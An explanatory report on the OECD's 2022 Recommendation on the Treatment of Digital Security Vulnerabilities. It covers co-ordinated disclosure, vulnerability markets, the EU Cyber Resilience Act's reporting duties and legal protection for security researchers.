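# The OECD's 2022 Recommendation on the Treatment of Digital Security Vulnerabilities

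## What the Recommendation is and how it came about

The Recommendation of the Council on the Treatment of Digital Security Vulnerabilities is an international policy standard on security weaknesses in software and information systems. The Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries and works on economic and social policy, adopted it on 26 September 2022 as OECD/LEGAL/0482. It covers who should repair a flaw that an attacker could use, who should install the repair, when the public should learn of the flaw, and how the law should treat the person who found it.

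The OECD Council can pass two kinds of formal act, which the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022) briefly explains. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment to a set of principles and is not legally binding. The OECD expects a Recommendation's Adherents, which can be OECD members or other countries that choose to join, to "do their best" to put the principles into practice. A government therefore breaks no law by doing nothing about vulnerabilities, and a software company has no duties under the Recommendation unless its own government creates some.

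### Terms and stages

*Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (Bernat, 2023) reproduces the Recommendation's definitions. A vulnerability is a technical weakness in a product or information system that someone can exploit to damage economic and social activities. A code vulnerability is in a product's code. A system vulnerability affects an information system in use, usually because somebody configured a product badly or never installed an update.

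A different party is responsible for each kind of vulnerability. The code owner, often called the vendor, develops and maintains a layer of code in a product and has to fix vulnerabilities in that code. The system owner runs products in its own information system and has to configure and update them. A researcher is a person or organisation that looks for vulnerabilities with the intention of reducing security risk. The definition does not require a qualification, an employer or the owner's prior permission. In co-ordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), researchers and owners work together on a solution and try to minimise what attackers can gain in the meantime.

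The OECD uses "vulnerability treatment" to cover four stages: discovery, handling, management and disclosure. To see how they fit together, suppose a small company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and each clinic runs it on its own server. A patient who books online gets a confirmation page whose web address ends in a number. Anyone who changes the number sees somebody else's booking, including their name, phone number and planned treatment.

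Discovery happens when a researcher with two test accounts notices that one account can open the other's booking. The test accounts are enough to prove the flaw, so the researcher looks at no real patient's data and reports it privately to the company. Handling is the company's job as code owner. Its engineers repeat the steps to confirm the report, find that the program never checks who is requesting a booking, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and send it to the clinics as an update. Management is the clinics' job as system owners. Each clinic has to know that it runs the affected version, judge how urgent the update is, and install it. Waiting until Saturday to avoid interrupting bookings is an ordinary decision about risk, unlike missing the update because the clinic has forgotten it owns the server. Disclosure is the public announcement, which describes the flaw, names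 the corrected version and usually credits the researcher.

The stages overlap more than they appear to in the list. The company will probably announce the flaw together with the update, because clinics need a reason to install it. Attackers can read the announcement too. Since the OECD counts a missing update as a system vulnerability, responsibility passes from the company to each clinic on the day the patch comes out.

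Handling alone can take months. Frei's slides for an OECD working party, *Markets for digital security vulnerabilities* (2024), give a median of 120 days from discovery to an available patch. The figure covers vendors with at least 15 vulnerabilities bought between 2015 and 2019 by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for their findings. It leaves out small vendors like the one in the example. The window of exposure is longer than the median suggests, because it lasts until the system owner applies the patch.

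Security specialists also name vulnerabilities by the stage they have reached in this process. A latent vulnerability exists in the code, but nobody has found it yet. The booking flaw was latent from the day the company shipped the feature, and it became a zero-day once somebody knew of it and no fix existed. (Some people use "zero-day" only for flaws that the code owner has not heard about.) After the patch comes out, the flaw is an N-day, where N is the number of days since the patch, and it remains dangerous in every clinic that has not updated. A forever-day never gets a fix, typically because the code owner has gone out of business or stopped supporting that version. Better discovery helps with latent flaws, faster handling with zero-days and better management with N-days. With a forever-day, the system owner can only isolate or replace the product.

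### From a conference topic to a Council act

The subject came up at the OECD's Global Forum on Digital Security for Prosperity in 2018, which drew 240 experts and 50 speakers from 40 countries. Participants debated disclosure by researchers, certification, whether companies may "hack back" at an attacker, and how to get manufacturers to design products securely.

Analytical work on vulnerabilities followed in 2020 and produced two OECD documents with nearly the same name. *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment* is the long background report, and *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment: Overview for policy makers* (2021) is the shorter version. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved the Overview on 30 November 2020, and the OECD published it the following February. Both documents contain boxes on governments' offensive use of vulnerabilities, on what it would cost to buy up most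 vulnerabilities, and on researchers who have faced legal threats. The long report adds case material, including URGENT/11, a group of flaws in an operating system for embedded devices that required many manufacturers to co-ordinate their repairs, and the work of the Karisma Foundation, a Colombian civil society group.

The diagnosis in the Overview explains why an economic organisation took up such a technical matter. Engineers had already worked out good practice for treating vulnerabilities, including CVD, but economic and social obstacles kept companies and public bodies from following it. One obstacle was legal, because the law in many places did not sufficiently protect well-meaning hackers from proceedings. Only governments can change the law, so a text for governments made sense, and the OECD announced that it would use the findings in a new Recommendation.

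The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of global technology firms, sent comments on the OECD's work during the drafting stage. It had a stake in the matter because in 2019 it had committed all its signatories to work towards a public policy for receiving vulnerability reports. The long report devotes a box to its commitments.

Two of the outside contributors, Stamboliyska and Wheeler (2021), described the 2021 publication in *Remember GDPR?* as the OECD's first policy guidelines on reducing risk through vulnerability management. They told companies to take the guidelines as seriously as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and predicted that new regulations were on the way. Stamboliyska worked for YesWeHack, a firm that runs paid vulnerability reporting programmes, and so had a commercial interest in companies following this advice. The comparison with the GDPR does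 not fit the Recommendation the Council adopted nineteen months later, which has no sanctions, whereas the GDPR carries fines. Their reason for welcoming the OECD's move is more convincing: many countries had no policy in this area, and companies were making up their own rules.

Sources differ on the date of adoption. HackerOne's *Recommendation of the Council on the Treatment of Digital Security Vulnerabilities*, an entry in a catalogue of security rules, gives 25 September 2022, a Sunday. The OECD's *Digital security* page gives 26 September for this Recommendation and for three others that the Council adopted the same day.

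### The companion Recommendations

Those four joined three older texts, and OECD (2022) presents all seven together in a *Policy Framework on Digital Security*. Bernat and Crean, two officials in the OECD's science and technology directorate, describe the Framework as a set of layers, with risk management at the base.

| Layer | Recommendation | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Digital Security Risk Management | 26 September 2022 |
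| Strategic | National Digital Security Strategies | 26 September 2022 |
| Market regulation | Digital Security of Products and Services | 26 September 2022 |
| Market regulation | Digital Security of Critical Activities | 11 December 2019 |
| Technical | Treatment of Digital Security Vulnerabilities | 26 September 2022 |
| Technical | Electronic Authentication | 12 June 2007 |
| Technical | Guidelines for Cryptography Policy | 27 March 1997 |

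The OECD issued its first security guidelines in 1992 and revised them in 2002. In 2015 it adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Security Risk Management*, which a 2022 text on the same subject partially replaces. The OECD had no separate Recommendation on vulnerabilities before 2022.

Related texts also address vulnerabilities. In the 2022 Recommendation on risk management, the OECD wants everyone who relies on digital systems to be aware of the part researchers play, and wants governments and organisations to look for vulnerabilities and address them "as soon as possible". According to Bernat and Crean, national strategies should set up ways of co-ordinating disclosure, and product policy can push suppliers to treat vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. The risk management Recommendation alone gives governments some reason to act, and the vulnerabilities Recommendation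 sets out how.

Ministers launched the four new texts on 14 December 2022 at a meeting in Gran Canaria, Spain, and welcomed them in the declaration they adopted the next day. Four non-OECD countries (Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania) joined the declaration, which is separate from adhering to the Recommendation. The ministers also used the declaration to call on the OECD for further guidance on vulnerability treatment, based on a better understanding of economic incentives.

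### What the Recommendation covers

Bernat and Crean group the provisions into five areas for government action:

1. Clarifying who is responsible for what. Software developers and system owners are often unaware that addressing vulnerabilities is a job they share.
2. Encouraging responsible researchers, and creating safe harbours that protect them when an owner threatens legal proceedings.
3. Fostering trust, above all by making sure that everyone involved can turn to at least one trusted co-ordinator, a third party who helps when researcher and owner cannot settle a problem between themselves.
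4. Bringing good practice into general use.
5. Closer co-operation at home and abroad. This includes shrinking the grey market, in which brokers sell vulnerabilities to buyers who have no intention of getting them fixed, and making the legal protection of researchers work across borders.

The second and third areas are based on an argument about what researchers do when a product's owner will not listen to them. Bernat and Crean point out that owners sometimes ignore researchers or threaten them. Some researchers may then publish the details without waiting for a fix, which exposes every user of the product, and others may sell what they know on the black market. On this view, protecting researchers mainly benefits users, because it encourages researchers to share information with people who will use it for repairs. The argument is plausible, but the strength of the case for legal protection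 depends on how often threatened researchers go public or sell.

In the fifth area, paragraph IX.2.e, the Council recommends that Adherents work with all stakeholders internationally to develop guidance for researchers. The good practice guidance does not supply it. Bernat leaves out when and how a researcher should publish if co-ordination fails, how long an owner may stay silent before counting as unresponsive, and the details of cases that involve many vendors, explaining that these questions are complex and need more discussion first. That is reasonable for a document aimed at policy makers, but researchers whose emails go unanswered need advice most, and the document offers them little beyond the suggestion to contact a co-ordinator.

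The Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved the guidance in May 2022, four months before the Council adopted the Recommendation it supports, and the OECD published the guidance on 25 January 2023. Because governments had to agree on the text, its wording is sometimes milder than what OECD staff write under their own names. It starts from the premise that "all products that include code may also include vulnerabilities", while Bernat and Crean write more bluntly that code "almost always has vulnerabilities". The difference matters a little, since a company could take "may" to mean that its own product is an exception, though the rest of the passage leaves little room for that reading. Bernat adds that a product that appears free of vulnerabilities today can become vulnerable later or in a different setting, and that owners should be ready for unsolicited reports.

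### Reporting and review

OECD Recommendations can include a duty to report back, which is the closest they come to enforcement. Under the companion text on risk management, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy must report to the Council on implementation, dissemination and continued relevance within five years of adoption, and at least every ten years after that. Its first report is therefore due by September 2027. If the vulnerabilities Recommendation follows the same timetable, the first report on it will be due by then too.

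In November 2024 the OECD's working party on digital security discussed the markets for vulnerabilities. Frei's slides for that meeting list the questions before the delegates, including whether the market has failed and what policy could draw sellers towards buyers who want the vulnerabilities fixed. The OECD is now reviewing whether all seven Recommendations are still suitable, and it already holds that the principles of co-ordinated disclosure and protection for good-faith researchers apply equally to AI models.

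## How firms and governments are asked to deal with vulnerabilities

The January 2023 guidance is a set of principles, so a company that wants a procedure has to put them in order itself. The booking flaw in the dental software is a convenient example for showing how.

### One report from intake to publication

Bernat asks researchers to report a vulnerability first to the owner of the affected code or system, as soon as possible after finding it and through a reasonably secure channel. They should do no more than they need to demonstrate the flaw, and document it clearly enough for an engineer to repeat the steps. They may not make payment a condition of reporting, and any offer of a reward has to come from the company.

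The company tries to reproduce the flaw, tells the researcher whether it has succeeded, and keeps the researcher informed through the repair and up to publication. Without these updates, the researcher cannot tell whether the repair is slow or the company has ignored the email. If the engineers trace the flaw to a calendar component bought from another firm, they have to involve that firm too.

The researcher should give the company "a reasonable amount of time" to write and test the patch. Both sides want to keep the period of exposure short, but Bernat also expects enough testing to make sure that the patch does not create a new vulnerability. The company then sends the update to the clinics, which should install it as quickly as their business and technical risks allow.

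The researcher and the vulnerability owner also have to agree on what to publish and when. As the OECD explained in its 2021 Overview, attackers can analyze a patch to find the flaw it repairs, so withholding the details after its release delays them only briefly. It can also help an attacker who has been using the flaw undetected. Most researchers and owners therefore want the details published eventually. The owner should credit the researcher publicly where it can, and use what it has learned to improve its development process.

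Two international standards give more detail for code owners such as the booking company. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports, working with researchers and disclosing vulnerabilities, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing them. Neither is much use to system owners such as the clinics. In 2021 no ISO/IEC standard dealt specifically with vulnerability management, so system owners had to rely on one control in ISO/IEC 27002, a general security code, and on national guides.

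### Disclosure policies and rewards

At a minimum, a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) gives researchers a secure way to make contact, and one paragraph can be enough for that. Bernat and the OECD describe a fuller version, which for the booking company would contain:

- the products and servers that researchers may test, with a scope no wider than the company's staff can cope with
- the conduct that the company allows and forbids, and the legal protection it offers to researchers who comply
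- how the company processes a report, how soon it replies, and whether a researcher can stay anonymous
- what credit or reward a researcher can expect
- when a researcher may publish the details or pass them to somebody else
- a reminder that a co-ordinator can help

The policy should be public and in plain language, and the company should not change it often. Bernat also advises owners to decide beforehand how they will respond to somebody who breaks the rules by accident and in good faith.

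In 2021 the OECD told researchers to respect the conditions in a vulnerability disclosure policy. In its 2023 text, it asks only that they make their best effort to follow them, and refers anyone who disagrees to a co-ordinator. The softer wording is sensible, since the owner writes the policy alone and could use it to forbid publication indefinitely.

Some owners also run a bug bounty programme, an open offer to pay for vulnerabilities found in stated products. Platforms such as HackerOne and YesWeHack connect owners with researchers and handle the reports and payments. According to the OECD, many organisations underestimate the cost, because a bounty works only if it has staff to handle reports quickly and consistently. A bounty also finds flaws after a product is designed, and a company that pays for it out of the secure design budget may end up with worse products. Rewards need not be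 money. The Dutch cyber security centre has had success with giving researchers a T-shirt that jokes about having hacked the government.

### Co-ordinators, and what happens when co-ordination fails

A researcher should turn to a co-ordinator when the code owner is unreachable, has no vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) or sets conditions that the researcher cannot accept. Owners can also ask a co-ordinator for help. The co-ordinator, often a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), can pass messages, give a technical opinion or organise a repair that involves many companies. When a flaw affects several vendors, the OECD's Overview follows international standards in recommending that the code owner best placed to fix it lead the work, with the co-ordinator in support. A country does not need its own co-ordinator if its companies and researchers can use a foreign or industry-run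 one that they trust.

However, a co-ordinator cannot make an owner repair anything. The guidance also includes no advice for researchers on when to publish or how long to wait. Bernat does not cover how to publish a VDP or how to decide which details of a vulnerability to make public.

A single deadline would be hard to defend because the OECD estimates that software repairs can take a few weeks, while hardware repairs may need six months or more. But the guidance could have offered a default period that the parties may extend, which would have given researchers a standard to cite. Without one, the researcher in the booking case has to choose between waiting and "full disclosure", which means publishing without the owner's co-operation. Publishing is dangerous for the clinics, but it may push an idle company to act.

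### Why companies spend too little

The process costs money at every step, and much of the benefit goes to other people. If the booking company ignores the report, the patients lose their privacy and the clinics have to apologise to them, while the company may lose nothing until customers leave. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality. The OECD lists further obstacles, including weak market incentives, managers who regard any vulnerability as an embarrassing failure, and a shortage of skilled staff. Small businesses, public bodies and traditional manufacturers that have started to sell connected devices have the most trouble.

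Frei and Rochfort tried to estimate the neglected cost in *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021), which the OECD summarises in its Overview. They calculated what it would cost to buy all the vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database at fixed prices of USD 250,000 for one of critical severity, USD 150,000 for high and USD 50,000 for medium. For 2020, the vulnerabilities of the top 500 vendors, which made up 81% of the database, would have cost USD 1.732 billion. Those of the top 50 alone made up 57% and would have cost USD 1.165 billion.

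These sums are small for the industry. The larger was equal to 0.003% of the combined GDP of OECD members. The eleven listed companies with the most known vulnerabilities would have spent, on average, less than 0.5% of their annual revenue on buying the vulnerabilities in their own products. American retailers accept losing 1.5% to 2% of sales to theft and other missing stock. Frei and Rochfort conclude that profitable vendors are "dumping" the cost of their defects on society.

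The OECD calls the idea of vendors buying everything at an arbitrary price "rather unrealistic and unfeasible", but values the estimate for the sense of proportion it gives. An offer of USD 250,000 for every critical flaw would attract many more people to the search, so the number for sale would rise above its 2020 level. The total also leaves out the cost of writing, testing and installing the patches. The estimate does support the narrower conclusion that the largest vendors could afford to do much more than they did.

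### Speed against testing

System owners were slow as well. In a 2019 survey cited in the Overview, organisations took an average of 102 days to test and fully deploy a patch, which the code owner may already have taken months to produce. Only 37% of respondents with a patching process had enough staff to patch promptly, and 85% of all respondents rated their organisation below the middle stage of maturity in vulnerability management. Although these figures are old, the reasons behind them persist.

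Some delays in patching came from neglect. The OECD estimates that a breach at the credit agency Equifax, which prompt patching would have prevented, cost the company at least USD 1.4 billion. Other delays were deliberate, because a factory may be unable to stop its assembly line for an update and a patch can itself do damage. Early patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two microprocessor flaws that became public in 2018, slowed computers down and clashed with some antivirus programs. The OECD therefore considers silent, automatic updates reasonable for consumer products but less so for an organisation's complex systems, and it warns against rigid legal deadlines for patches.

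*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, describes new examples of the danger, all within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November, and the company later found a "latent defect" in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for its outage the next day.

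Also on 17 November, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network used for classified communications. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed this to patching. Many organisations had been installing urgent updates since an October alert about vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after the updates. The NSA described the outage as "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, because organisations often install patches during planned maintenance.

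The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The case that hurried security patches were to blame is strongest for the NSA, because a senior official there linked the two on the record. Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for. In *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026), McAfee repeats a newspaper report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed security fixes when speaking to members of Congress, but that report relied on three anonymous sources.

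DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if people are careless. Clayton also expects more outages, though Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) gives a broader explanation, the modernisation of old infrastructure.

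Waiting to patch has also become more dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report from the same month, which found attackers using language models to reverse-engineer patches and exploit the flaws those patches fix. A clinic that puts off its update until Saturday takes a bigger risk than it would have in 2021. The OECD's advice to weigh each patch by its risk still makes sense, but it requires staff who can test an urgent patch in hours, and few of the organisations in the 2019 survey had such staff.

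### Governments as buyers of vulnerabilities

Governments run vulnerable systems too, so much of the advice to companies also applies to them. The OECD urges them to lead by example: adopting co-ordinated disclosure in their own agencies and making vulnerability treatment a condition of public contracts. The United States ordered its federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies in 2020. Governments also write the rules that others must follow, and many operate the computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) that co-ordinate disclosure.

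Some governments also want vulnerabilities left open, because their police forces, intelligence services and armed forces use unrepaired flaws to break into phones and networks. These agencies can find the flaws themselves or buy them. The OECD divides the trade into three markets. On the white market, researchers deal with the code owner, with or without payment. The black market is illegal and supplies attackers. Grey-market brokers sell to intelligence agencies and makers of phone-hacking tools, among others, which is legal in some countries. Many experts told the OECD that well-funded agencies can outbid code owners for the most serious zero-days, which raises prices and draws researchers away from the people who could repair the product.

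Stockpiling means keeping such a vulnerability secret for later use. It may serve a legitimate purpose, such as a criminal investigation or counter-espionage. But everyone who uses the product, including the government's own citizens, remains exposed in the meantime, and the stockpile can leak. Criminals and foreign governments have obtained exploits stockpiled by a government and used them against others.

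The United States and the United Kingdom each decide such cases through a vulnerabilities equities process, and each has published a charter for it. The "equities" are the competing interests. When an agency finds a zero-day, officials weigh its intelligence value against the risk to the country's digital security, then either tell the code owner or withhold the information. Outsiders can read in the charter what the government claims to take into account, but they can't check a particular decision, because publishing it would reveal the flaw.

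A researcher who reports a flaw to a government CSIRT has to trust that the report will not reach an agency that wants to exploit the flaw. In the Overview, the OECD therefore calls for separating defensive agencies from offensive ones, with transparent rules on what happens to a report. It says only that strict separation "seems to be a step in the right direction", and that it is "not yet clear" how governments can prove themselves trustworthy. Some experts would go further and make the receiving agency independent, like a data protection authority, or set up an international non-profit co-ordinator.

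The OECD has fewer answers for the grey market. One idea is an international fund that would buy vulnerabilities in open-source software. Another is to allow bug bounties only under the authority of the code's owner, a vendor that relies on it, or people committed to fixing it. Depending on the wording, this rule might bar the Zero Day Initiative, which pays for flaws in other companies' products. The OECD wanted more research on the size of the market before making firm recommendations.

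### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

The same distrust explains why most of the experts the OECD consulted preferred voluntary reporting to governments, even for vulnerabilities that could affect critical services. They feared that people would stop looking for flaws if the law made them report to an agency they did not trust. According to the Overview, a government that makes reporting compulsory should have the reports handled by a transparent body that is independent of other agencies and whose only aim is to get flaws repaired.

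The Overview's example of a worrying proposal was a Chinese draft that limited public disclosure of a vulnerability before the authorities had been told. The final rules, the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, took effect on 1 September 2021. Companies that supply network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not it has been used in an attack. The ministry would usually learn of a flaw like the one in the booking software before a patch existed. The government therefore learns of many flaws before they are fixed, which the OECD's experts wanted to avoid.

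The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) also makes reporting compulsory, but for far fewer cases. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which covers most hardware and software on the EU market. They must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that they repair before anyone exploits it. The booking company would have to report only if its records or a clinic's showed that somebody had been harvesting patients' details.

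The deadlines, as given in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

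These deadlines are for reporting flaws, not fixing them, so they do not conflict with the OECD's warning about rushed patches. They have applied since 11 September 2026. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its full product requirements follow in December 2027. Manufacturers therefore had to start reporting exploited flaws more than a year before most of the Act's rules on secure design apply. Open-source software stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, join the reporting system on 11 December 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

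A manufacturer files its report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT forwards it to the CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the CSIRTs also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce product rules. The reporting duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so it can cover a forever-day, a vulnerability that will never be patched.

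There is a good case for making this reporting mandatory. A company under attack has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a voluntary system fails when companies act on them. An early warning lets a CSIRT alert hospitals or power companies, which can disconnect the affected product even if there is no patch. The argument for secrecy is also weaker than usual, since at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. Because the duty falls on manufacturers, it does not force independent researchers to report to a government. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, argues that sharing this information makes the whole EU market more resilient.

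The main objection concerns the information the system collects. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) describes the result as a constantly updated register of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in Europe, and an extraordinary target for thieves. The OECD had already warned in 2021 that leaks become more likely as more organisations learn of a flaw, and that some national response teams (CSIRTs) are not independent of agencies with an offensive role. A manufacturer that sells across the EU cannot choose which national teams receive its report. The first CSIRT to receive the report can delay forwarding it for cybersecurity reasons, but only in exceptional circumstances and under conditions the Commission laid down in December 2025.

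The burden on companies is a lesser objection. Manufacturers have to type each notification into a web form because the first version of the platform has no connection for automated reports. The day before the duties began, the German industry association Bitkom reported in its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared. Less than three months later, the German government said in its first assessment that the reporting procedures were working but that there were still problems with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

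## Legal protection for researchers who report vulnerabilities

Anyone who reports a flaw also admits to testing someone else's product or system. In a 2021 report, the OECD notes that researchers and attackers act in much the same way and differ mainly in intent, which outsiders cannot always see. Some owners respond to a report by sending a lawyer's letter or calling the police, and the law often gives them grounds to do so.

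### How a report can break the law

Six areas of law can catch a researcher who means well.

| Area of law | How it can apply |
|---|---|
| Criminal law | Opening a stranger's record to test a flaw may count as illegal access to a computer. |
| Copyright | The report reproduces the owner's code, or the researcher got round a technical lock to study it. |
| Trade secrets | A former employee finds the flaw through inside knowledge, or breaks a non-disclosure agreement. |
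| Data protection | The test reveals personal data, and the GDPR has no explicit exemption for security research. |
| Contract | The researcher breaks the terms of a bug bounty or a software licence. |
| Export control | Sending testing tools or technical details abroad may require a licence. |

Criminal law on computer access varies considerably between countries. The Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention (the Budapest Convention) requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right", but lets them limit the offence to people with dishonest intent. Canada and Chile required malicious intent when the OECD wrote its report. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not require it, and its wording is vague enough to cover much ordinary research. Export control has worried researchers less since 2018, when the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement,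 which agree on export licences for sensitive technology, exempted vulnerability disclosure.

Contracts can put researchers at legal risk even when the owner has invited the testing. Amit Elazari, one of the experts who advised the OECD, reviewed bug bounty policies and found some that held researchers to a licence forbidding the techniques they would need. Asking about a reward is also risky, because an owner may treat the question as extortion. Some owners threaten researchers with that accusation to get the details immediately and for free, and to make them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

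Prosecutions are rare in the United States, and convictions are rarer, but a threat can be enough to stop a researcher from publishing. In a 2015 survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason for not working with an owner on disclosure. In a separate study, almost a quarter reported legal threats or action over their research. These figures support the OECD's view that legal risk discourages co-ordination. Slow responses from owners also discourage it, and changing the law on hacking would not have prevented them. In the 2015 survey, 32% of researchers had gone public because an owner missed its timelines.

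### Two disputes over voting software

In 2015 Joaquín Sorianello reported a vulnerability to Magic Software Argentina (MSA), whose electronic voting application was to be used in an election the following week. MSA brought criminal charges. Three days before the vote, police raided Sorianello's apartment and seized his electronic equipment. A year later a court dismissed the case, finding that he had neither accessed MSA's systems unlawfully nor caused any harm.

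The second dispute concerned Voatz, an American company that makes a mobile voting application. In 2018 it reported a University of Michigan student for illegally trying to hack the application, and the FBI investigated. Voatz said the system the student had tested was outside the scope of its bug bounty programme on HackerOne. However, the company added that exclusion to the programme's page after the student, who was working on a class assignment, had found the vulnerability.

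Two years later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found further flaws in Voatz's system that could let an attacker change, block or expose a person's vote. Several local and state elections had already used the application. Because of how Voatz had treated earlier researchers, the MIT team reported its findings to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Voatz disputed the severity of the flaws and publicly attacked the researchers, but an independent audit that Voatz had requested confirmed their findings. HackerOne ended its partnership with Voatz in March 2020.

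A co-ordinator gave the MIT team a way to report without dealing with Voatz alone. The student had relied on the company's published rules, which Voatz could change at will. In the 2023 guidance, Bernat asks owners to track, explain and document any change to a vulnerability disclosure policy. Such a record would at least have let the student prove what the rules were on the day of the test.

### Promises, guidelines and statutes

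The simplest protection is an owner's promise in its vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. Microsoft's bug bounty terms extend the promise to accidental and good-faith breaches of the terms, which the company also promises not to report to the police. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorisation, so an owner that authorises testing in its VDP removes the basis for a charge under that Act, as long as the researcher stays within the limits of that authorisation. Since September 2020, US federal agencies have had to commit in their own policies not to recommend or pursue legal action, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

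This promise gives researchers no protection where the owner has no policy, and little where the policy is ambiguous or contradicts the terms of service. It also binds only the owner. The booking company from the earlier example could promise not to sue, but the clinics, which own the servers, could still complain to the police. A company's promise can't stop a prosecutor in another country from bringing charges either.

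In 2012 three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in a chip that many car brands used in their immobilisers. They told the chip's manufacturer and wrote a paper for a security symposium. Volkswagen then went to an English court, which ruled in June 2013 that the researchers had to withdraw the paper. Volkswagen agreed to its release in August 2015, after the researchers offered to remove one sentence. Neither a promise from the chip manufacturer nor protection under Dutch law would have barred Volkswagen from suing in England.

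Guidelines for prosecutors are a second kind of protection, and the Netherlands is the OECD's main example. When Dutch prosecutors decide whether to investigate or charge a researcher, they consider whether the person followed the owner's disclosure policy. If there is no policy, they look at the general principles of co-ordinated disclosure, so the researcher can still have some protection. But the police may still investigate if they suspect that the researcher went too far, and the guidelines do not stop an owner from suing.

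A statute can offer firmer protection, because a legal defence or exemption does not depend on the goodwill of an owner or a prosecutor. But it helps only those who meet its conditions. France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic protects people who report vulnerabilities in good faith to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and to nobody else. ANSSI can alert the owner without naming the researcher. The protection does not cover exploiting the flaw, infringing intellectual property or publishing the details later, so it suits academics poorly. Many researchers turn to ANSSI only after contacting the owner without success.

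Such laws are also hard to pass. Latvia tried to amend its cybercrime and IT law in 2017, but the state police insisted on a register of researchers, which would have ended anonymous reporting. Other opponents wrongly feared that anonymous attackers could break into government systems without being sued. In 2021, the OECD doubted that legislators could write an explicit exemption for good practice, because good practice has too many exceptions and keeps changing.

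### What the OECD asks for

In his slides for the working party, Frei lists establishing legal protections for researchers among the aims of the 2022 Recommendation. Bernat and Crean take this to mean safe harbours that also work across borders, and each Adherent can decide how to provide them.

The OECD's advice to owners changed between 2021 and 2023. In the good-practice annex to its 2021 Overview, the OECD said that a VDP should "create a safe harbour" for researchers who comply. In the corresponding passage of the 2023 guidance, Bernat instead asks the owner to define the conditions under which it will not "initiate or support legal action". This is a weaker promise but a more accurate one, because an owner can answer only for its own conduct. The word "support" is also useful, because a company that promised only not to sue could still help a prosecutor build a case.

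Bernat also added that code owners should support researchers who face wrongful legal proceedings, a point missing from the 2021 annex. If a clinic took the researcher in the booking case to court, the company would be expected to defend the researcher publicly. This support is no substitute for immunity, but a statement from the code owner that the testing was reasonable could influence a judge.

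### National law since the 2021 report

The OECD relied on a 2018 study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, which found some protection in only three EU countries: the Netherlands, France and, to a lesser extent, Lithuania. Several governments have acted since.

| Country | Position in the OECD's 2021 report | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Framework limited to public communications networks | June 2021: law on lawful searches for vulnerabilities |
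| United States | Owners can authorise testing | May 2022: Justice Department policy against charging good-faith research |
| Belgium | Guide from 2020, built around owners' policies | February 2023: legal protection even without the owner's permission |
| Germany | Not among the three countries with protection | November 2024: draft exemption, which lapsed when parliament was dissolved |
| Portugal | Not among the three countries with protection | December 2025: exemption in the cybercrime law |
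| United Kingdom | Not among the three countries with protection | December 2025: security minister announced work on a statutory defence |

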